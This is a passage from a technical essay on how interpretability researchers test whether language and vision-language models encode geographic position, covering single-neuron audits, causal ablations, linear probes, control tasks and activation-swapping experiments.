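Theory does not settle which code a trained model uses for position, so a tester has to examine the model, and the simplest thing to look for is a single neuron. In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the activation vector that reaches it. One sum, the gate, passes through a function called SiLU, which brings strongly negative values close to zero. The neuron's output is the result multiplied by the other sum. If the gate is 3 and the other sum is −2, SiLU turns the gate into about 2.86 and the output is about −5.7. If the gate is −6, the output stays near zero for any ordinary value of the other sum.

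Each neuron also has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's output and adds the result to the activation vector that later layers take as input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A neuron can output large positive numbers in some contexts and large negative ones in others, so the layer may add the neuron's vector for one purpose and subtract it for another. Some researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and describe each one separately.

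### From firing to effect

To test a neuron, the researcher first finds out what makes it fire by running the model on a large collection of inputs, sorting them by the neuron's output and reading the ones at the top. These often fall into several groups with no obvious connection. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates such groups automatically and revises the explanation of each to match the neuron's activations more closely. A neuron passes if one or a few short descriptions cover nearly all its strong firings on inputs the researcher did not use to write them.

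The result depends on which activations count as strong. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Including weaker activations makes the same neuron look less specific. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The tester should choose the threshold before looking at the results.

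The next step is to find what the neuron adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It acts on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, which connects two topics that otherwise look unrelated. The name does not appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires. When its gate is open, the neuron's activations are always negative, so a tester who read its output vector without checking the sign would get the effect backwards.

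A neuron passes this step if its output explains the contexts in which it fires. Cammarata found that the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings often came just before the word "boat". His tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so it missed the connection.

Then the tester uses the description to predict the neuron's behaviour on new inputs. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to a second model, which judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The second model also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Silencing a neuron can raise the original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Using the simulated activations in place of the real ones reversed 73 percent of the recoverable increase. Finally, the researchers used the descriptions to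 write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent would be less impressive in a search for a rare place. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2 percent of the flagged passages would be correct. Random text is also an easy contrast, because the description "Japan" would separate a Shibuya neuron's passages from random ones almost perfectly despite being too broad. The tester needs near misses, such as passages or photographs from Ikebukuro, another Tokyo district.

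A description can correctly predict when a neuron fires even if the neuron doesn't affect the model's answer. In 2023, even the most confident descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates, and little or no causal effect when researchers intervened on the neurons. The last step is therefore to silence the neuron, or replace its value with one from another input, and check whether the answer changes as the description implies. To pass, the description must meet two conditions: the effect is larger than when randomly chosen neurons are treated the same way, and answers change little on inputs where the neuron was quiet.

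*Detection Is Not Enough* shows how a neuron can look important and fail this step. It re-examines a classifier that detects hallucinated answers from neuron activations. A penalty in the classifier's training kept most of the weights at zero, and one neuron's weight was 1.65 times the next largest. That neuron failed all six independent checks. With a weaker penalty, the classifier gave positive weight to 219 neurons and its accuracy rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. The original penalty had made one neuron look central to a signal that was spread across many. The original group of neurons did pass a causal test, because changing their outputs improved the model's score on a test of faithfulness and changing random neurons did not.

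Pushing a neuron far outside its usual range can suggest a role that the neuron doesn't normally have. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, up and then down, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model said it was a smallpox virus. But the strongest pushes added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical activation vector at that layer. Ordinary inputs may never drive the neuron that far, so the reply is evidence of what the output vector can do when amplified, and much weaker evidence of what the neuron normally does. The project used a single prompt, and when it reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, 536 reproduced.

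### Neurons for places and cultures

The best-known neurons for places come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In 2021 Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described "region neurons" in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. These responded to a region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and script, and many also fired for the right part of an unlabelled world map. The researchers estimated that about 4 percent of neurons were regional, based on the English words that activated each neuron most. One covered the Northern Hemisphere and responded to bears, moose and conifers as well as to maps. Others covered only the American West Coast or New York. Different versions of CLIP had neurons for different regions.

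The CLIP model in that work was a convolutional network, where a "neuron" is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image, so the finding may not hold for a transformer's hidden units. Region neurons also respond to whatever people associate with a place, which is broader than position. A neuron that fires for Japanese script and food could fire just as strongly for a ramen shop in London.

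In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (EACL 2026), Zhao, Choenni and colleagues looked for similar neurons in three vision-language models. They used CVQA, a collection of questions about pictures from many countries, to find neurons that responded more to one of 25 cultural groups than to the rest. When they switched off the neurons for one culture at a time, this harmed answers about that culture much more than answers about others in all three models. The neurons tended to cluster in certain layers of the part of the model that produces text.

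This is better causal evidence than a list of pictures that make a neuron fire, but it applies to sets of neurons, and a set can matter even when no single neuron in it does. The questions cover food, traditions and popular culture as well as landmarks. A neuron that helps a model identify an Ethiopian dish may contribute nothing to working out that a street is in Addis Ababa.

Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado, with a rare second use for tornadoes, so text-processing neurons can be at least as specific as an American state. None of these works tests for a neuron selective for one neighbourhood within a city. The published evidence on selectivity therefore stops at roughly the scale of New York, and it is still unknown whether models have more specific neurons.

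Qwen3-8B has too few neurons for each of the 1.5 million square kilometres in the most built-up 1 percent of Earth's land to have its own. It has easily enough for each of a few thousand large cities to have one, and perhaps for a district as famous as Shibuya to have one too. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car. If the same is true of places, a small model might have a neuron for Japan where a larger one has neurons for Tokyo and Osaka. Nobody has published a comparison of place neurons across model sizes.

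A tester could check how selective a neuron is by showing the network photographs of Shibuya, Ikebukuro, Osaka and Seoul, in that order, and noting where the neuron's output drops. A neuron for Japan should respond about equally to the three Japanese locations, while a neuron for Tokyo should respond less from Osaka onward and a neuron for Shibuya from Ikebukuro onward. Photographs of Japanese restaurants abroad would show whether the neuron responds to location or only to culture.

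A random worldwide sample is a poor substitute. If a Shibuya neuron fires on one photograph in ten thousand, there is a 55 percent chance that it won't fire on any of 6,000 photographs, the number in Anthropic's test of geolocation. A sample drawn from the right places can also mislead if it is small, because an irrelevant neuron may appear to distinguish the places by luck. With ten photographs from Shibuya and ten from Ikebukuro, the chance that an irrelevant neuron responds more strongly to every Shibuya photograph than to any Ikebukuro one is 1 in 184,756. In a model with 442,368 neurons, two or three would be expected to do so. The tester therefore has to choose the neuron on one set of photographs and test it on another.

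### The dispute over how readable neurons are

A search of this kind is worthwhile only if we can describe what most neurons do, and for several years most researchers thought we couldn't. Cammarata cites two low estimates from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

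Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In his view, neurons that seemed to combine unrelated concepts had mostly started with one concept and extended it to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A tester who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated jobs.

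He also retrained InceptionV1, the image-recognition model that provided the best-known examples of neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had seemed interpretable. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This strongly challenges the idea that a network of that size must mix unrelated concepts, but it doesn't show what auditors will find in networks trained without those improvements.

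Cammarata warns against treating the 90 percent figure as precise, acknowledging that it depends on the threshold chosen for weak activations and on what one counts as a single job. For example, two idioms with the same meaning in different languages could count as one job or two. This choice matters a great deal when searching for places, because a neuron whose one main job is "Japan" could be readable but too coarse to identify a neighbourhood.

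Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts the router chose, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced how each neuron interacted with others and found that most had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest.

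In a model with a loss of 2, measured in the usual natural-log units, a 2.9 percent rise means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. That average change is modest, but average loss is a poor measure of a rare skill. Suppose one token in ten thousand names a neighbourhood, and silencing weak activations cuts the probability of the right name from 37 percent to 0.005 percent. The skill would be gone, yet the average loss would rise by less than 0.05 percent. A population code for position, in which many neurons each respond weakly, could therefore disappear with almost no change in the overall loss. Repeating the experiment on geotagged photographs would show whether this happens.

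Other groups have found neurons useful without relying on Cammarata's count. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents as parts for building circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026). A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents, partly because they used the numbers in an MLP's output vector as neurons instead of the hidden units. When Arora and colleagues used hidden units and a better way of estimating each one's contribution, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of latents and reproduced behaviour equally well.

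About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Of these results, this one is closest to the last stage of geolocation, when the model has recognised a place and has to recall facts about it. But the task gives the model the city's name, so it doesn't show how a model would recognise the city from a photograph.

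Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the activation vector at the same time in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. A neuron can still fire in many contexts, as the one for "John" does. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A tester who has identified what a neuron adds in one layer can therefore compare it directly with neurons in other layers.

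There is also evidence against using single neurons as the unit of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared them with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Neurons gave a less complete account of what the network computed and were harder for people to understand, because the network's representations were spread across many neurons. Cammarata's retrained model suggests that some of the mess in early image networks came from their architecture, so AlexNet may be a poor guide to newer ones. But the comparison measured how much of a network's behaviour the explanations account for together, which Cammarata's 90 percent figure does not.

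This is also his critics' main worry. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes several of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make any of the underlying problems easier, though in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he called outright dismissal of the field ill-considered. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

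Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be right because Hilton's is a judgement about how much of a model's working researchers understand, while Cammarata's is an estimate of how many neurons have a main function that someone can state. Researchers could know the main function of every neuron and still not understand how the model works. *Media Monitor* also reports that Cammarata accepts it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

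The choice of inputs is another weakness. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations unlike the training data, and that outsiders can't tell whether the methods apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures. The 2026 results on language models come from neurons processing text. A neuron that adds "Lisbon" after "capital of Portugal" may or may not do so for a photograph of a tiled façade, so anyone testing geolocation has to repeat all the steps with images.

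### How many neurons a skill needs

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear job, a tester still has to know how many of them produce an answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this for next-token prediction in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It used the 2.9 percent rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a fixed limit and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within it.

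Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The smaller share supports the view that larger models are sparser. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold. The same thing happened in every family of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token.

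| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Cammarata could not explain 2 to 4 percent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. If the same share of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were unexplained, about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. The other 275,000 or so would have functions we could describe, but no one could work out how they combine by reading their descriptions one at a time.

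The mixture-of-experts result also looks less sparse when every active neuron is counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the original rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 percent of them to stay within the loss budget.

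Routers can make neurons look more specific than they are. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If a router sent most patches of Japanese street scenes to one expert, neurons in that expert would fire almost only on Japan, even if their weights did not distinguish Japan from Korea. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. An auditor who finds a place neuron in a mixture-of-experts model should also run its expert on tokens from other places.

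The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 include those for everything involved in predicting a token, such as grammar, spelling and style, not just geolocation. In the circuit from Arora and colleagues, about a hundred neurons were enough for a single choice between verb forms. Naming a neighbourhood probably takes a number between the two, but no one has measured it.

Fact recall is the closest case that has been tested directly. Shone and Dunlap traced how a model recalls facts and found that the information reaches the answer by several paths. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could tell what each contributed even though the fact was spread across them. If a model recalls places this way, it would often still answer "Lisbon" after a tester silenced the neuron most closely associated with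 Lisbon.

A network could also arrive at "Shibuya" by combining many small rules, without having a neuron for Shibuya itself, and the neuron behind each rule could pass every step of the test. In a combination code like the 3-5-7 example, the neurons would fail the first step, because no short description would cover the places each one fires for. If Cammarata's estimate holds for neurons processing photographs, such codes should be rare among strong activations, and the search should find readable clues more often than neurons that no short description fits.

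To find out how many neurons the skill takes, a tester can compare two answers that differ only in the neighbourhood. For photographs from Shibuya, the tester estimates how much each neuron raises the log odds of "Shibuya" over "Ikebukuro", keeps the neurons with the largest effects, and replaces the outputs of the rest with their averages over photographs from both neighbourhoods. Repeating this with 1, 10, 100 and more neurons kept shows how accuracy changes with the number of neurons. If one neuron restores nearly all the accuracy on new photographs, the choice between the two neighbourhoods is localized. If accuracy rises slowly until thousands are kept, the choice is distributed over neurons, even if each one has a clear function. A single direction could still carry it.

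## Testing single directions with linear probes

Even when thousands of neurons contribute to an answer, a single weighted sum of their activations can give it exactly. Fitting a linear probe is a way to find that sum. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set the pattern for probing geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, Meta's family of text-only models, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. For the largest model, a linear probe predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91 on places that were not used to fit it.

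### Fitting the probe

The researcher puts the recorded activation vectors in the rows of a matrix A and the true coordinates in the rows of a matrix Y, and subtracts the average from every column. Nearly all of this work uses ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The solution is exact:

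W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. W has two columns, which are the directions for latitude and longitude.

The penalty matters because activation vectors are long. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, fitted probes on 100 French towns and tested them on 900 others. With thousands of weights and only 100 towns, a probe without a penalty can match any coordinates exactly, even random ones. To choose λ, researchers fit the probe on some of the training examples and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the rest. They should choose the layer this way too, because picking the best of 80 layers on the test data inflates the score.

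Longitude in degrees is an awkward target for a worldwide probe because it wraps around at 180°, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out. A tester can avoid this break by having the probe predict a point's three coordinates on a globe, (cos φ cos θ, cos φ sin θ, sin φ), where φ is latitude and θ is longitude. The probe is still linear. Degrees work well for a probe that covers only one city.

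### Layer, token and prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² rose through the first half of Llama-2's layers and then levelled off. R² peaks at different layers in other networks, so a tester should try every layer before concluding that a network doesn't represent geographic position. The choice of token also matters because a place name often takes several tokens, and in models that process text from left to right, only the last of these has a vector that can reflect the whole name.

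The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model for a place's location improves probes. Asking Llama-2 for the coordinates made little difference in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, although putting ten random tokens before the place's name lowered the score. Decoupes and Guille tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that asking where a town is gave consistently better probes than the name alone. The results may differ because Decoupes and Guille probed only the final layer, where a network may no longer hold information that the prompt doesn't call for.

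In the same study, compressing a model's weights to 4 bits also made the probes worse. Compressed models with 70 billion or more parameters did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion. An auditor should therefore probe the model at the numerical precision it normally runs at.

### What the probe can learn without a map

Suppose a network has one direction for each country and no finer information about location. A linear probe for latitude can weight each country's direction by roughly that country's latitude, such as 36 for Japan and 39.5 for Portugal. The probe would then predict each place's latitude as that of its country's centre and get a high R², although nothing in the network encodes latitude.

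Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so lower is better and random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place a missing country correctly relative to others, but not in absolute position. This is some evidence of structure beyond country membership, but Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that directions for larger or overlapping groups of places could produce the same result.

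In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the score simple word associations could explain. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same places. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country, and every method he tested ordered places poorly within countries. He measured this ordering by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlating what was left, so a probe that recovers only the country scores zero. Testing for neighbourhoods requires the same calculation with cities in place of countries.

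A control task measures how much a probe can learn from arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for grammatical labels such as "noun". The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a nested-bracket task from *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on the real labels reached 100 percent accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 24 percent, which is what position in the sequence alone would give.

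Probes that predict coordinates are scored by R² instead of accuracy, and simply shuffling the coordinates is a weak control for them. If every place in the test set is new, no probe can predict its shuffled coordinates, so the control score will be near zero or negative no matter how much the probe can memorize. A better control for photographs is to assign each landmark a random location and put different photographs of it in the training and test sets. A high score on this control would show that the probe can memorize a location for each landmark.

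Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Such a model is also a useful control. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) used a probe to read map coordinates from a network trained on routes through Manhattan, with an R² of 0.988. The same probe reached about 0.5 on an untrained copy, so a score of 0.5 on the trained network would not have been evidence that training had produced a map.

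### What probes find in photographs

The broadest test on photographs is *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, by Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues. They sorted about 4 million Flickr photographs into 40 groups by content, such as streets, food and musicians, sampled 5,000 from each, and added 5,000 photographs of landmarks. They took at most five photographs from each small region to reduce the bias towards Europe and North America. They fitted ridge probes at every layer, using either a summary token or the last input token. The table gives R² for some of the models without a text prompt.

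| Model | Trained with text | Streets | Landmarks | Objects | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE-large | No | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2-giant | No | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | No | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| CLIP-large | Yes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
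| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The models trained on images alone are weaker, but the largest of them still does fairly well on streets. In the fairest comparison, between models trained on the same image collection, MetaCLIP-huge, which also used the captions, reached 0.73 on landmarks with 600 million parameters, while the best image-only model reached 0.56 with 7 billion. Training on text seems to help a great deal, and the choice of photographs matters just as much. A tester who used only close-ups of objects would find almost no information about position in any of these models.

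Locatelli and colleagues then asked the vision-language models to guess the latitude and longitude of each picture. Qwen's R² on landmarks rose from about 0.75 to as high as 0.88. Gemma's scores still fell through the later layers, but less sharply than without the question, when some dropped below zero, which is worse than guessing the average position. Prompting with twenty random tokens brought no significant gain, so the improvement came from the content of the prompt.

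Probes can read a position from Gemma's earlier layers, but someone who probed only the last layers, using prompts that asked no question, would have concluded that the model didn't represent position at all. Auditors should therefore record activations while the model is doing the task they care about. Even then, a probe that scores well in the last layers may be reading the coordinates the model is about to write instead of the steps that produced them.

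The results from photographs do not resolve the country objection. Locatelli and colleagues split their data at random, so pictures from the same country could appear in both the training and test sets. They report no test on held-out countries and no control task.

### From R² to kilometres

A probe's typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the quantity it predicts. At an R² of 0.88, that is 35 percent of the standard deviation. If the latitudes in a collection have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, or about 2,800 km, the typical error is nearly 1,000 km. The next table compares this error with a city that is 20 km long from north to south, with photographs spread evenly along it.

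| R² | Error as a share of the spread | Error worldwide | Error within the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 80% | 2,200 km | 4.6 km |
| 0.75 | 50% | 1,400 km | 2.9 km |
| 0.88 | 35% | 960 km | 2.0 km |
| 0.988 | 11% | 300 km | 0.6 km |
| 0.9999999 | 0.03% | 0.9 km | 2 m |

These figures cover latitude alone, so the full distance error is larger. Locatelli and colleagues also measured distance errors directly for five vision-language models on landmarks, without a prompt. The median errors were 963 to 1,174 km overall, 753 to 960 km in Europe, where most of the landmarks are, and more than 5,000 km in Oceania.

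These errors are far larger than those of GPT-4.1, which placed 61 percent of the photographs in one collection within 1 km in the test by Grainge and colleagues. The models and photographs are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the probes missed a skill the probed models have. The probes recover only roughly where a photograph was taken, and they don't test whether a model can identify the neighbourhood.

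The probes may also underestimate what is linearly readable. Each was trained on 5,000 photographs or fewer to fit as many as 3,584 weights per coordinate, and more photographs might have improved it. A tester can ask the model to locate the same photographs and compare its errors with the probe's. If the model's median error is 40 km and the probe's is 1,000 km, the direction the probe found is not precise enough to account for the model's answers.

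### Whether the signal is concentrated

Locatelli and colleagues also refitted the probes using only the activation dimensions with the largest weights. In every model they tried, about 40 percent of the dimensions were enough for nearly the full R². In the Qwen models, the top 10 percent gave 90 percent of the best score. They conclude that geographic information is concentrated in a small subset of dimensions.

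For the larger Qwen model, 10 percent is 358 numbers, far too many to call the position localized in any one of them. But a weighted sum of those numbers is still a single direction, so the result describes how the direction is laid out across the vector and doesn't settle whether one direction carries the skill.

The claim that the information is concentrated also needs a comparison with a probe refitted on a random tenth of the numbers. Suppose every number carried the same faint signal with its own independent noise, and all of them together gave an R² of 0.75. A tenth of them would then give 0.23, or 31 percent of the full score. Qwen's 90 percent rules out this simple kind of even spread. But if most of the noise were common to all the numbers, for instance because the photograph itself was ambiguous, a tenth could give 90 percent however evenly the signal was spread. If the random tenth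 did almost as well as the top tenth, the information would be redundant, not concentrated.

It is also doubtful that the same direction works for every kind of photograph. Locatelli and colleagues compared the longitude weights from different image groups and found an average correlation of 0.61 in LLaVA but only 0.33 in the larger Qwen model. Noise in the fitted weights lowers these figures, so a better test is to fit a probe on streets and use it on landmarks. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this kind of test with types of place, such as cities and natural landmarks. In the largest Llama-2 model, leaving a type out of the training data raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the model's directions for different types are largely the same.

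Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights lined up with the probe's direction, and found some that tracked location fairly well on their own and similar ones for dates. Fixing the output of one date neuron in Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This is causal evidence for only one neuron's role in dates, and only at the scale of decades.

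De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for geographic patterns without fitting a probe. They gave Mistral-7B the names of about 20,000 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states, and mapped each number in the activation vectors of three layers. About 15 percent of the numbers (1,841) passed their threshold for Moran's I, which is high when nearby places have similar values. Most geographic concepts seemed to be spread over many numbers, and single numbers often mixed several concepts. One number was high for New York State and Northern Ireland, and also rose from north to south through Italy.

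The prompts account for part of this. Every prompt for a place in Northern Ireland included the words "Northern Ireland", and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so neighbouring places would have had similar values even if the model contained no information about them. The gradient through Italy is more interesting because those prompts named only the town and its province.

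De Sabbata and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. Of its 32,768 latents, 99.53 percent never became active for any of the place names. Of the roughly 154 that did, 67 (more than 40 percent) showed a clear spatial pattern, including one for southern Italy.

### A pyramid in Rome

A probe can read geographic position from a model's activations, and Locatelli and colleagues also tried to change it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a photograph of the Step Pyramid in Egypt. In an early activation vector, they took the half of the numbers that had the largest probe weights and replaced them with those from a photograph of the Trevi Fountain in Rome. The model then described the Step Pyramid as being in Rome.

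Most attempts were less successful. Replacing 40 percent of the numbers made the model place Cologne Cathedral in Paris, but the same edit did not make it place the Eiffel Tower in Cologne. Longer outputs became repetitive or mixed the two scenes, and one edit produced a "Taji Palace" in Rome. The researchers also tested 208 pairs of pictures, counting an edit as a success if the model named the new location and kept the original landmark.

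| Share of numbers replaced | New location named: top-weighted / random (%) | Landmark kept: top-weighted / random (%) | Both: top-weighted / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 / 0 | 93 / 96 | 0 / 0 |
| 50% | 12 / 2 | 33 / 41 | 2 / 1 |
| 60% | 78 / 41 | 12 / 20 | 11 / 6 |
| 70% | 93 / 83 | 5 / 10 | 4 / 7 |
| 100% | 97 / 97 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

The scoring required exact matches, so a misspelled landmark counted as a failure and the true success rates may be higher. At 60 percent, the top-weighted numbers moved the location almost twice as often as random ones, so the probe found numbers that matter more than average. But the best success rate was only 11 percent, or about 23 pairs. In most of the other cases, the edit replaced the landmark along with its location.

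These results are also evidence against the location being carried by a small subset of the numbers. The top 10 percent of the numbers were enough for a good probe, yet replacing the top 30 percent never moved the location. Replacing the whole vector almost always did, so the information passes through it. Either the rest of the vector holds enough of the old location to outweigh the new one, or the numbers that best reveal the location to a probe are not the ones that later layers use.

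Swapping individual numbers is also a crude way to test a direction, because it changes everything else those numbers encode, including what the building looks like. A more precise edit would change the activation vector only along the latitude and longitude directions, but the study doesn't report one.

### Probes within a single city

No published probe reads position within one city from photographs. The closest studies use place names, descriptions and routes.

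Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 on 19,838 places in New York City, including schools, churches and public housing. The R² was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest, so even the largest model's error was 80 percent of the spread. When they left out one borough at a time, the largest model's error was 0.433, not much better than the 0.5 of random guessing. They attribute the low scores to how obscure most of the places are. The probe may therefore have failed because the model had not learned where the places were, in which case the result would not show how it encodes locations it has learned.

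Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Los Angeles and London. They asked three open models to describe locations in the two cities and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before further training, two models did worse than a description picked at random, and the third did only slightly better. Locations with similar activations were scattered almost at random across the map. Training on local descriptions improved both the answers and the probes' results, but these probes were nonlinear, so they do not test for a single direction. In both studies, probes performed poorly when the models' geographic knowledge was weak. A tester should therefore probe only places that the model can locate correctly when asked.

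The Manhattan network avoids this problem because it has learned its city very well. Beckmann and colleagues studied a transformer trained on random walks through the streets. Its input is a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. They computed a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging the activation vectors recorded there and subtracting the overall average. The intersection whose average was closest to the current activation vector was the correct one 99.7 percent of the time.

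They also predicted latitude and longitude from these directions, which gave the R² of 0.988. Manhattan is about 20 km from north to south, so the error is roughly 600 m, or several blocks. The network's activations identify the exact intersection, but the coordinate probe gives only the part of town. The same could be true of a model that names neighbourhoods.

The intersection directions also affect what the network does. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the current intersection and added the one for another, and in 93 percent of 200 cases the network took a turn that was correct from the new position. Directions for random intersections worked 8 percent of the time. Directions taken from a trained probe worked at most 59 percent of the time, another sign that the direction a probe reads can differ from the one the network uses to store the information. They did not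 show that the network uses the map coordinates.

This is strong evidence that a network can store thousands of places within a city as overlapping directions. But this network's only task is to navigate one borough, and its input lists every turn, whereas a vision-language model has to work out the position from a photograph.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that language models locate a place by combining nearby reference points at several scales, and that larger models will add finer ones, down to neighbourhoods. This is a middle position between representing places by coordinates and representing each place separately. A probe fitted to places worldwide could not test the conjecture, because losing the finest scale would barely change the probe's R².

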